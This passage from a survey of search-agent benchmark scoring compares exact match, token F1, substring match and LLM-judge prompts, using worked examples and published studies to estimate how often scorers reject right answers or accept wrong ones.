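| *UniCoRn* | A Qwen model | Close to the version in *CORE*, with changes to the output format |
| Liu, Sun and Tan | GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4.1 for borderline cases | Lists many permitted differences; rejects only for specific faults |

Liu, Sun and Tan say that their prompt follows the benchmark's own grader, but two changes make it more tolerant. It lists differences the judge should overlook, including missing middle names, honorifics, accents, subtitles, and endings such as "Inc." or "FC". It also reverses the default by having the judge return "no" only if the answer is factually wrong, contradicts the reference answer, or lacks essential identifying information, whereas the version in *CORE* has the judge return "no" for anything that is not clearly equivalent.

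Most of the listed differences are harmless, but it is risky to have the judge overlook a missing part of a date, such as the year, as long as nothing contradicts the reference answer. For the Kelsby library, "4 May" could then be marked right when the reference answer is "4 May 1894". The year was the hard part of that question, and an agent that never resolved the conflict between its sources could leave it out and still get the mark. A careful judge might treat the year as essential, but the prompt doesn't require this.

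Some prompts ask only whether two answers are equivalent, with no extraction step and hardly any rules. For GAIA, Liu, Sun and Tan use a judge that decides whether the predicted answer is equivalent to the labeled one. *UniCoRn* uses a similar one-line prompt for some of its tests. Such prompts include no rule for hedged answers or lists, so the result depends on how the judge model tends to treat them.

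Jin and colleagues use an equivalence prompt for web research questions and a different one for older sets such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue. With the second prompt, the judge sees a list of acceptable answers and passes a response that means the same as at least one of them. The list helps with aliases that the judge might not know.

*Search More, Think Less* (2026), from the phone maker OPPO, gives its judge a more detailed prompt. The judge may overlook differences in grammar, word order, name format and units of measurement that do not change the core meaning. It should also accept an answer that contains the reference answer, for example next to an alternative name, but reject one that is ambiguous or evasive. These instructions conflict if an agent lists three candidates and one is right, because the response contains the reference answer but is also ambiguous.

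*TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most lenient about where the answer appears. Its judge, GPT-4o, reads the whole response as a "deep research report" and checks whether the right answer appears anywhere in it, including in a table or the middle of a paragraph. The answer needs no particular format, and the agent does not have to present it as its conclusion. *TOOLSMITH* takes this prompt from earlier work on research agents that handle images and applies it to all 13 of its benchmarks, including some with one-word answers.

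This rule is close to a substring match that accepts synonyms, except that the judge should also say "no" if the report contradicts the right answer. A report that names the right answer among several candidates without choosing one does not contradict it, so a judge that follows the prompt strictly would pass the report. The rule makes some sense for a user who will read the whole report, but less for a question with one answer, where choosing between the candidates is much of the task.

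For most of the search questions in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), the scorer tries exact match first and sends only the answers that fail to a judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. This reduces calls to the judge and lets it accept right answers written in an unexpected form. An answer passes if either method accepts it, so the combination can never be stricter than exact match alone. It also keeps the mistakes of exact match, because wrong answers that pass, such as "vitamin", never reach the judge.

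### Teaching tolerance by example

OpenAI wrote another widely used prompt for SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. The prompt consists mostly of worked examples (few-shot prompting), and the judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Researchers have used it well beyond SimpleQA. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (2025), on training groups of agents to use tools, uses it as its judge prompt. *MEMENTO* (2026), which is about models reading very long texts and is separate from *Memento*, was still using it in November 2026.

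The main examples use the names of Barack Obama's daughters, Malia and Sasha. According to the copy in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025), "sasha and malia obama" is correct because capitals and order don't matter. A model can also say that most people would answer Malia and Sasha but that it isn't sure, since hedging is acceptable if the response includes the full answer and nothing wrong. "Malia" alone is incorrect because it is incomplete, and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect because of the extra name.

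Other examples deal with details that a reader can work out from the question. The copy in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts "Michelle" as the name of Obama's wife, "1.75" for a height in meters, and several spellings of a Korean name. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer is 120k, 115k and 124k are correct because both round to 120k, while 113k is incorrect because it rounds to 110k. This rule is much clearer than BrowseComp's small margin of error, and it would reject 410 meters if the reference answer were 412.

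Researchers have also edited the examples, and the edits matter most when an agent lists alternatives. One example response says that the daughters are either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. The original prompt, as reprinted in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), labels this response incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, labels it "not attempted", as does *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart.

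Neither grade counts as correct, so moving a response between them doesn't change the share of right answers. The move does matter if the researchers also report how often a model was wrong when it answered, because the response no longer counts as an error. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) has an edit that does change the share of right answers. Its judge rejects a list of possible answers only if none of them is right, so the response about Malia, Sasha, Jackie and Joey would pass. That rule suits the paper, which studies how models can give vaguer but safer answers. In a test of search agents, it would reward guessing.

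### One question, six responses

Take an invented question: "What is the highest hill in the county where the designer of the Harrow Point lighthouse was born?" The reference answer is "Tarrow Hill". The hill is 412 meters high, and local people call it the Old Shepherd. Six agents give these final answers:

- **Exact answer:** "Tarrow Hill"
- **Answer with units:** "Tarrow Hill (412 m)"
- **Answer with a citation marker:** "Tarrow Hill (3)", where 3 is the number of a source
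- **Alias:** "The Old Shepherd"
- **Three candidates:** "Tarrow Hill, Dunmere Fell or Ivel Top"
- **Right name, wrong choice:** "Some guides name Tarrow Hill, but the highest is Dunmere Fell."

A person who wants one definite answer would accept the first four answers and reject the last two. In the table, 1 means the rule accepts the answer and 0 means the rule rejects it, except for F1, which gives partial credit. The string rules compare the whole text inside the quotation marks.

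| Response | Exact match | GAIA's rule | Token F1 | Substring match | BrowseComp judge | SimpleQA judge | *TOOLSMITH* judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer with units | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer with a citation marker | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alias | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three candidates | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
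| Right name, wrong choice | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| **Total out of 6** | **1** | **1** | **3.24** | **5** | **4** | **4** | **5 or 6** |

The marks for the three judges follow from the wording of their prompts, assuming that each judge obeys its instructions and recognizes the Old Shepherd as Tarrow Hill. A judge that didn't recognize the local name would probably reject it, which would lower that judge's total by one.

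Exact match and GAIA's rule each reject three correct answers. Substring match accepts five answers, only one more than it should, because its errors partly cancel out. It rejects the alias and accepts both of the bad answers, so half of its marks are wrong.

The F1 column is harder to interpret. The citation marker lowers the score less than the height does only because it adds one word instead of two. The list of candidates scores 0.44, while the alias, which is correct, scores 0. An agent that named a different hill, such as "Dunmere Hill", would score 0.5 because its answer shares the word "hill" with the correct one.

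The *TOOLSMITH* judge should accept the list because the right answer is in it. The last response is hard to judge because it contains the right name, which supports a "yes", but also contradicts the right answer, which supports a "no". The instruction about contradictions should probably take precedence, but the prompt doesn't make this explicit.

Small edits to the other prompts would also change the totals. With the wording from *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, the SimpleQA judge would accept the three candidates and its total would rise to 5. The BrowseComp-Plus prompt that Liu, Sun and Tan print could have the same effect, depending on what the judge extracts from the list. The answer fails if the judge extracts "None", but matches if it extracts the whole list, because the prompt accepts any answer that contains all the essential information in the reference answer.

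The string rules depend just as much on the extraction step. If the agents had followed GAIA's formatting instructions, the answer with units and the one with a citation marker would both have been plain "Tarrow Hill", and exact match would have accepted three answers instead of one. If the question writers had also listed "Old Shepherd" as a reference answer, exact match would have accepted all four right answers and rejected both wrong ones, as the BrowseComp judge does. But question writers would have to think of every acceptable form of every answer in advance.

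## How often do strict rules reject right answers?

In studies that have measured it, exact match rejects roughly 6% to 14% of right answers when the agent gives a short final answer in the expected place. It can reject nearly all right answers if the scorer can't separate them from the surrounding text.

### Marking the same answers twice

To measure false rejections, researchers save one set of answers and mark it by two different rules. Running the agent again for the second marking would not work, because agents rarely give the same answers twice. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a company's business agent, reports four complete runs on the 53 easiest questions in GAIA's public set. The agent scored 44, 43, 43 and 43, but five questions changed between right and wrong even between the two most similar runs. Marking one run with exact match and another with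 a judge would have made it impossible to separate these changes from the effect of the scorer.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, reran its models after finding that exact match had rejected "the entire limb" because the reference answer was "entire_limb", and a range of numbers because the model had typed a longer dash. The rerun kept exact match but gave the models a fixed list of options for the affected questions. This was a sensible repair, but comparing the old and new scores can't show how many right answers the scorer had rejected, because the prompt had also changed.

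Even with saved answers, the gap between two scores is not the same as the number of false rejections. Let *p* again be the share of right answers, *r* a scorer's false rejection rate and *a* its false acceptance rate, with the subscripts s and t for the strict and tolerant scorers. Then

tolerant score − strict score = *p*(*r*ₛ − *r*ₜ) + (1 − *p*)(*a*ₜ − *a*ₛ).

The tolerant scorer accepts some right answers that the strict scorer rejects, but it also accepts more wrong ones. To tell them apart, someone has to read the answers on which the scorers disagree.

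A small gap between two scores can also mislead, because a scorer's errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. *ReCoQA* (2026), which presents a set of multi-step questions about real estate, marked four models' answers with exact match and with an LLM judge, and the two scores never differed by more than 0.31 points. But the judge rejected some right lists because the items were in reverse order, and it accepted some lists as answers to "how many" questions. The paper concluded that exact match was the more reliable scorer for its data.

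Researchers who correct a scorer after reading the answers may also notice mainly the errors that hurt their own system. *MagTrace* (2026), which tests how well AI systems trace findings about magnetic materials through the scientific literature, guarded against this by applying each correction to every system and reading every answer whose mark changed. Over one series of corrections, the measure of correctness rose from 0.574 to 0.716 for one system and fell from 0.568 to 0.531 for another.

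### What human raters accepted

The largest early study, *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), used people as the second scorer. It collected more than 23,000 ratings of answers to SQuAD, a reading test in which a system finds the answer in a Wikipedia passage, and included only answers that did not match a reference answer. Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference answer and the system's answer. They counted the system's answer as equivalent if it conveyed at least the same information as the reference, left out nothing important, and added nothing misleading or superfluous.

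The raters judged 55% of these non-matching pairs to be equivalent. In one pair, the system answered "Napoleon" and the reference answer was "Napoleon's". Another pair gave the same range in meters and in centimeters. When two people rated the same pair, they agreed 92% of the time.

The 55% figure is a share of only the pairs that failed to match. Most answers did match, so the figure is not the share of right answers that exact match rejects. Bulian and colleagues also compared exact match with human marking on all the answers from three systems. The last two columns of the table are derived from the scores in that comparison.

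| System | Exact match | Human marking | Share of right answers that exact match rejected | Share of rejected answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6% | 83.3% | 14% | 41% |
| XLNet | 88.6% | 96.7% | 8% | 71% |
| Luke | 89.8% | 96.8% | 7% | 68% |

Exact match rejected a smaller share of the right answers from the two stronger systems, but a rejected answer from those systems was more likely to be right. A strong system makes few real mistakes, so false rejections make up more of its apparent failures. As agents improve, a strict score therefore depends more on how they word their answers. For example, if a scorer rejects 8% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, about 3% of its rejections are mistakes when an agent gets 30% of the questions right, and about 60% are mistakes when the agent gets 95% right.

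These systems are old, and copying a phrase from a passage is much easier than searching the web. SQuAD also has about three reference answers per question, while many search benchmarks have one. Bulian and colleagues found that with only one reference answer, each system's average token F1 was about 7.5 points lower.

*LMMR* (Song, Zhuang and Shi, 2026) reports a similar effect on MuSiQue. Its method chooses passages for a small language model to read before it answers. The method's exact-match score was 20.3% with one reference answer per question and 23.5% when the scorer also accepted the dataset's aliases. So about one in seven of the answers accepted with aliases had failed without them only because the model used another listed name. The four other methods tested gained nearly as much.

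Aliases do not cover every harmless difference. According to *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), reference answers in multi-hop datasets sometimes begin with a preposition that a correct response leaves out. An agent that replies "Kelsby" would fail if the reference answer were "in Kelsby".

### Search agents on BrowseComp-Plus

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison for search agents in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*. They tested 15 ways for an agent to search and read the BrowseComp-Plus collection, and marked the results with both exact match and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. The exact-match score was lower every time, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Their own method scored 37.2% with the judge and 34.5% with exact match, a difference of about 22 questions out of 830.

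In the ten set-ups that scored above 30% with the judge, the exact-match score was 6% to 10% lower in relative terms. If the judge was always right, and exact match accepted nothing that the judge rejected, then exact match rejected 6% to 10% of the right answers. This is fairly low for a test with such varied answers, probably in part because the agents put their final answers between tags, so the scorer did not have to find them in a paragraph.

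Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, provide better evidence that finding the answer is the harder step. They record a wrong answer that a model gave from memory to a BrowseComp-Plus question, put it back into the conversation as a hint, and test whether the model corrects it when it searches or receives evidence.

In part of the study, a strict program marked each response by finding a line that began "Exact answer:" and comparing the rest of the line with a list of accepted answers. To check the program, the researchers had two LLM judges re-mark 1,770 of the outcomes. The judges agreed with it on 96.6% and 95.9% of them. Most of the disagreements involved responses in which the program could not find an answer line. On the 1,515 responses where it could, both judges agreed with it 98.2% of the time.

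### The citation marker and the missing units

Pagadala and colleagues also describe two cases in which the strict program failed badly. The first came from a synthetic test of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with 800 responses, half with a wrong hint in the conversation and half with no hint. The prompt told the model to cite its source with a short marker in brackets. When the model put the marker after its answer, the parser (the part of the program that extracts the answer) kept it as part of the answer, so the result no longer matched the reference answer.

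In one experiment, a parser rejected 646 of 800 correct responses because a marker followed the answer. It accepted 154 of the 400 responses given without a wrong hint and none of the 400 given with one. The hint therefore seemed to have lowered accuracy by 38.5 points, which was the kind of effect the researchers were looking for. After reading the responses, they deleted the marker and ran the same parser again, and it accepted all 800.

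The model answered every question correctly both with and without the hint. The hint changed only how often the model added the marker, from 246 responses without it to all 400 with it, and this difference in formatting produced a large gap between the two scores. If the program had rejected the same share of right answers in both groups, both scores would have been too low, but equal.

In the second case, Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron, an open model with 30 billion parameters, passages with enough information to answer each question. The program marked 24 of 36 responses correct. In six of the other 12, the model had given the right number followed by a unit or description, such as "students" or "albums", while the list of accepted answers had only the bare number. Accepting those six would raise the score from 67% to 83%. By that count, the program had rejected six of 30 right answers,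 or a fifth.

The evidence for the units case is a little weaker, because an AI model reviewed the 12 rejected responses after the results were known and was not blinded to them. The finding is probably still sound, since a number followed by the thing it counts is easy to check. In both cases the researchers kept the strict marks as the official results and reported the corrections separately. Neither case shows how common such errors are, since one came from an artificial test and the other from only 36 responses.

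Similar parsing errors have distorted other benchmarks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines the scorer for a set of tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The original scorer dropped the decimal point when it read an amount, and accepted only 8 or 9 of each model's 96 answers. After a correction, it accepted 87 to 91 of the same answers. When the reference answer was zero, the scorer could also reject an exact zero and accept 0.10. Fixing this raised the number of accepted answers by four per model.

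A near-zero score is a good reason to read some of the responses. Song and colleagues tested Nemotron Nano 4B on 7,405 HotpotQA questions and scored its raw output by exact match. Between 0.30% and 0.45% of its answers matched, or about 22 to 33 answers. A model from another family with only 0.8 billion parameters scored at least 33% on the same questions.

The larger model's token F1 was about 8%. A correct two-word answer inside a 48-word response would score the same, as would many wrong answers that share a few words with the correct one. The paper doesn't report a second marking of this model's answers, so the score doesn't show whether the model failed to answer the questions or answered them at too much length.

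### Badly formatted answers and missing answers

An agent that never answers also gets no mark, but that is not a false rejection. In one part of their study, Pagadala and colleagues showed two agents a wrong hint and then had them search on their own, for 25 episodes each. The program found no readable answer line in 68% of Nemotron's episodes and 32% of those from Qwen3.5, another open model. These figures alone don't show that the program rejected many answers over their format, because an episode with no readable answer line may contain no answer at all.

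The breakdown for all the search episodes in that experiment suggests otherwise. Nemotron left 118 of 203 episodes without a readable answer. In 92 of them it returned no text at all, and in 23 it wrote the answer line in bold, which the program did not recognize because the formatting symbols came before the words "Exact answer:". Qwen3.5 left 50 of 199 episodes without a readable answer. None of these was empty. The text in 31 of them ended by repeating itself, and only four had the answer line in bold. Most of the unreadable episodes from both agents had used all 20 rounds of searching.

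The distinction is clearest in the 51 episodes where Nemotron received the decisive passage at the start and could then search without limit.

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Readable answer, right | 21 |
| Readable answer, wrong | 5 |
| Right answer in bold, rejected by the program | 4 |
| Searched to the limit and returned no answer | 19 |
| Other unreadable responses | 2 |

The strict score is 21 out of 51, or 41%. Removing the symbols for bold text raises it to 25, or 49%. No change to the scorer could recover the 19 episodes in which the agent gave no answer, although it had the evidence throughout.

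Changing the harness can sometimes get an answer from an agent that stopped without giving one. Wang, Chen and colleagues took runs that had ended without a final answer and had the model continue from the saved transcript, with an opening answer tag already in place and no more tools. This produced an answer in about 93% of the runs they tried it on, though that is not an accuracy figure, because the answers could be wrong. They rightly stored these answers separately from the original results, since the model had written something new.

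### Re-marking GAIA runs

A figure for GAIA is harder to find. *KAIJU* (2026), which presents software for running AI agents, reports scores of 15.7% and 12.6% for two versions of an agent on 127 GAIA questions. The developers say that many of the rejected responses contained the right value inside a longer explanation, but they don't say how many. GAIA's instructions ask for the value alone, so the scorer was applying the rules as written. But the scores don't distinguish an agent that found the right value and explained it from one that found nothing.

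The study of the business agent rescored all 803 of its stored GAIA runs with the official scoring code. The new scores matched the old ones for all 218 runs that had already been scored. This shows that the rule gives repeatable results, but not whether it is too strict. Testing that would require scoring the same runs with a tolerant scorer and having people check the disagreements. Published comparisons of that kind seem to be rare, even though GAIA has been in use since 2023.

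### Should format count?

A strict rule makes sense because programs often have to use an agent's answer and may need it in a particular format. If a library database has a numeric field for the number of books, "4,000 volumes" could cause an error even though any reader would understand it. An agent that can't follow a format is less useful for this kind of work.

Strict rules also take little compute and give the same result every time. The GAIA leaderboard page justifies its near-exact matching on the grounds that each question has only one correct answer. LLM judges can be much less consistent. For *Causal Memory Policy*, researchers had a judge mark the same 50 outputs 20 times, and the measured accuracy ranged from 30% to 38%. The judge ran on a remote service whose configuration changed between calls. The researchers did not report its marks, partly for this reason.

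The argument about format holds only if the scorer checks the format the agent was told to use. In the citation-marker case, the model followed its instructions and lost the point for doing so. In the units case, the prompt asked for a concise answer on its own line, and adding "students" after a number doesn't break that rule. The argument is stronger for GAIA because its instructions tell agents in advance to leave out units. Even there, a benchmark meant to measure research should not give the right number with an unwanted unit the same zero as a wrong number.

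A developer can often fix a model's answer format without changing its research ability. For example, *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition based on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, uses a scorer that compares answers by position, so one missing or extra line can make a model lose credit for everything after it. The organizers wrote a light parser to repair surface problems such as item labels left in the answers. On the same responses, the parser raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 points and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Scores for runs that were already clean did not change, and the parser could not help with empty answers.

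Asking for short answers can also raise exact-match scores. Song and colleagues report that their method's exact match on HotpotQA, with ten candidate paragraphs per question, rose from 46.4% to 53.3% with a uniform instruction to answer briefly. Unlike the parser, the instruction made the model answer again, so some of the gain may have come from better answers and not only shorter ones.

The simplest solution is to report the two skills separately. For Nemotron's 51 episodes, that would mean reporting that 26 had a readable answer and that 21 of those 26 were right:

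26/51 × 21/26 = 21/51, or 51% × 81% = 41%.

An agent could raise the 81% by answering only the easy questions, so that figure should not be reported alone. Pagadala and colleagues recommend counting every episode in the total and reporting explicit refusals and unfinished runs separately. Re-marking the unreadable responses under tolerant rules would then show how many were right answers in the wrong format.

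Some teams already produce the data needed to answer this question. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), like *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, marks answers first by exact match and then with an LLM judge. The number of answers that fail the first check but pass the second is an estimate of how many right answers exact match rejected, and reporting it would take one extra line in a results table. A person would still need to read a sample of these answers, because the judge may have accepted some wrong ones.

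## How often do tolerant judges accept wrong answers?

One LLM judge accepted about 3% of wrong answers in a test on legal questions. Another accepted at most 5% of the wrong answers that researchers planted to test it. A scorer can do much worse when the wrong answers resemble right ones. A rule-based program accepted half of a set of wrong answers designed to fool it.

### How a wrong answer gets through

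A near miss is hard to catch because most of it is right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena, a test in which agents operate websites. The question asked for the total time of a walk followed by a drive, and the reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, and an LLM judge accepted the reply even though the total is 53. The agent had not added the two times, so the judge needed to do so before it could compare the answers.

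When a model answers with a list of candidates, the judge's instructions often determine whether the answer passes. *CIPHER* (2026), a test of reasoning across anonymized records, tells its judge to be lenient. If the correct answer is records 283 and 285, the judge should accept "1, 2, 283", which misses one record and adds two wrong ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) instead tells its judge to reject a response that gives several answers to the same question without choosing one. A more capable judge model would not fix the errors that *CIPHER*'s rule allows, because it would only follow the rule more closely.

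Negation mainly causes errors in programs such as substring match, which accepts "The library did not open on 4 May 1894" because it contains the date. A language model can understand "not", but it may have more trouble connecting the denial to the date in a long response. For example, an agent might quote the date from a newspaper and explain two paragraphs later that the report was about another library.

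A judge that looks for any mention of the reference answer may also accept a response that mentions the right answer but settles on a wrong one.

Finally, a judge may rely on its own memory instead of the reference answer. Suppose many tourist websites credit the Harrow Point lighthouse to Thomas Arkle, the building contractor. A judge model trained on those pages might accept his name even though the reference answer is Edwin Sorley. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) allows its judge to mark an answer correct using a "world knowledge override", to be used sparingly. An override can help when the reference is wrong, but it can also lead the judge to accept a common mistake. The judge was about 92% accurate on short answers, but that figure doesn't show how often it used the override or whether it was right to.

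Giving the judge a source document might make it less dependent on memory. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges checked answers with and without the source text. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of faults a judge finds with the share of its reported faults that are real, rose from about 0.2 without the source to between 0.34 and 0.48 with it. This is a large improvement, but even the higher scores are poor. BrowseComp-Plus already has verified evidence for every question, so researchers could try giving the judge that evidence along with the reference answer.

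### Why agreement can hide false acceptances

Researchers usually check a judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers and reporting how often the judge agrees with the human grades. This percentage combines false acceptances with false rejections. For a strong agent, the sample contains few wrong answers, so the percentage is a poor measure of how often the judge accepts them.

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The table compares three imaginary judges with a person who marks every answer correctly.

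| Judge | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90% | 0 |
| Lenient | 0 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 95% | 0.64 |
| Strict | 50 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 95% | 0.77 |

A judge that accepts every answer would still agree with the human grader 90% of the time, because the grader marked 90% of the answers correct. The lenient and strict judges agree with the grader equally often, although the lenient judge accepts half of all wrong answers and the strict judge accepts none.

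The last column shows a common correction for agreement by chance. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected from how often each marker says "correct", then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ).

Kappa makes it easy to spot the judge that accepts everything, but it is much less helpful for distinguishing the judge that accepts half of all wrong answers from the judge that accepts none. Both have kappas between 0.61 and 0.80, which a widely used scale labels "substantial" agreement. Readers need the two error rates separately to tell these judges apart.

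*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, gives enough detail to calculate both. Its LLM judge and human raters marked GPT-4o's answers as follows:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge accepted few wrong answers, although its overall agreement with people, 88.3%, is lower than that of either 95% judge in the imaginary example. People marked 28% of the answers wrong, and the judge accepted about 3% of those (0.9% of all answers). It rejected 15% of the answers that people marked right (10.8% of all answers). Most of its disagreements came from being stricter than people, for example when an answer was consistent with the facts but not specific enough. The human marks seem fairly reliable, since the two raters had a kappa of 0.88.

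Other judges err more often by accepting wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of solutions to math and general reasoning problems. For the best three, roughly 60% to 65% of the errors were false acceptances, compared with under 8% in the legal test. These shares also depend on how many right and wrong answers each judge had to mark. Still, they show that it isn't safe to assume LLM judges are generally lenient or generally strict.

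### Checks on short answers

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) includes a test closer to how search benchmarks are marked. A DeepSeek model compared short answers with the reference answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The researchers wrote 200 test answers, half equivalent to the reference and half not, and the model labeled 195 of them correctly.

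The judge accepted at most 5% of the wrong answers in this sample, because the test included 100 wrong answers and the judge made five errors in total. It may have accepted none, since the errors could all have been false rejections or "uncertain" verdicts, which counted as not correct.

One of the researchers also reviewed 127 real answers from models. Three were too ambiguous to label, and the judge agreed with the reviewer on 120 of the other 124, or 96.8%. This is good evidence that the judge handled ordinary answers well, though again the figure doesn't separate wrong answers it accepted from correct answers it rejected.

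In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defenses for agents' memories, an LLM judge agreed with the researchers on 23 of 24 answers. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from 79% to 99.9%, so the judge could plausibly disagree with people on one answer in five.

The same study compared a program that detects when an agent has declined to answer with a human annotator on 108 answers. The two agreed on 91, but the 108 answers contained only 23 different texts. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than it would be with 108 different answers, because a program that classifies one common refusal correctly can get credit for it many times.

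### How closely judges match people

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 language models with human raters on 1,994 answers. The answers came from six datasets, including 342 from HotpotQA, and most of the systems that produced them could use retrieved documents. Three people marked each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 against the reference. Each model marked it twice, with the answers in a different order, and the study averaged the two marks to reduce any effect of position.

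The researchers first calculated the correlation between each judge's scores and the average human scores. A judge with a high correlation tends to give higher scores to the answers people score higher, but all its scores can still be too high. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores about 0.3 points too low, whose correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa was only 0.45. A judge that scored 0.3 points too high would have the same problem and would accept wrong answers.

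Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 also passed the researchers' test of agreement. For that test, they averaged each model's kappa with each human rater and compared it with the humans' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. A model passed if its average was no more than one standard deviation below the humans' average. Four models agreed with the humans noticeably more than the humans agreed with each other. The researchers say this could mean that these models are more reliable or that they oversimplify difficult cases.

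Larger models were not always better judges. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had a kappa of 0.811, while the newer Llama 3.1 with 405 billion had 0.790. GPT-4.1, the original judge for BrowseComp-Plus, reached 0.792, close to the human average. GPT-4o-mini, which Wang, Chen and colleagues used to mark BrowseComp-Plus answers, had a correlation of 0.804, just above the cut-off. The ranking may not hold exactly for search benchmarks, because these raters could give half marks and many of the questions needed longer answers.

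*VeriWeb* (2025) tests search agents on 302 tasks that require long chains of web research. The answers contain an average of 5.7 items, such as a company, a sales figure and a scientist's name. An LLM judge scores each response from 0 to 10, so a false acceptance here means a score that is too high, even if it is below 10.

The researchers sorted one agent's responses into five bands by the judge's score, picked ten at random from each band, and had people score those 50 responses. The people chose the same band as the judge for 24 responses and a higher band for the other 26. Of the ten responses that the judge scored from 6 up to 8, people put nine in the top band.

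The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.92, and 92% of the scores were within two points of each other. *VeriWeb* treats this as support for the judge, which is fair for ranking agents. But the correlation doesn't show that the judge was consistently harsher than people on responses of middling quality. Han and colleagues illustrate the same problem.

This check is reassuring about false acceptances, because people agreed with the judge on all ten responses in the top band. But the sample is small. If a quarter of the judge's top scores were too high, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. All 50 responses also came from the same agent, built on OpenAI's o3, and another agent from the same company caused more trouble.

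### How closely judges match each other

In a separate test, the *VeriWeb* team had two judges, o3 and GPT-5, mark the saved responses of four agents eight times each. The table shows the average score and the standard deviation over the eight runs.

| Agent | o3 as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 36.3% ± 0.4 | 36.0% ± 0.4 | 0.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% ± 0.5 | 33.2% ± 0.2 | 1.0 points |
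| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% ± 0.3 | 29.4% ± 0.2 | 1.3 points |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 26.0% ± 0.1 | 21.0% ± 0.6 | 5.0 points |

The judges' scores differed by less than two points for three agents and by five for o4-mini. The agents ranked in the same order in all eight runs with either judge. However, o4-mini was 4.8 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash with o3 as the judge and 8.4 points behind with GPT-5.

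The researchers read the o4-mini responses to find out why. Many mixed the correct answer with irrelevant or noisy text, and GPT-5 often marked these as incorrect. This could mean that o3 was too lenient, GPT-5 was too strict, or both. The human check covered only the o3 agent's responses, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The result also shows that a judge's consistency isn't evidence of its accuracy, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time will give stable scores. When o3 marked o4-mini's responses, its average ranged only from 25.9% to 26.1%, the narrowest range in the test, yet the two judges disagreed most on these responses.

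For the other agents, repeated marking by one judge changed the score a little more. The o3 judge's scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 33.5% to 35.3%. That agent trails the leader by 0.9 points in the paper's main results, which use a single marking run, and by an average of 2.1 points over eight runs.

Using the same judge for every agent doesn't remove this problem. *The Price of Safety* argues, correctly, that a judge's errors cancel when researchers compare two systems, provided the errors don't depend on which system produced the answer. The o4-mini case probably breaks that condition, because its responses were noisier than the others and a lenient judge would help it more.

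Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied judges that mark responses against a list of criteria. One specialized judge made 92 errors on HealthBench, a test of medical responses. When three LLM judges marked the same items, 55.8% of their verdicts repeated the error, about twice the researchers' predicted baseline of 27.5%.

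Combining judges didn't solve this. In the same comparison, the median verdict of the three LLM judges was not more accurate than the best single judge on any dataset, and was up to 12.8 points less accurate. This comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because the researchers used the same data to pick the best one. Marking a short answer against a reference is also simpler than applying medical criteria, so judges may share fewer errors on that task. Even so, two LLM judges that agree should not count as two independent opinions.

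### The checklist of Zhu and colleagues

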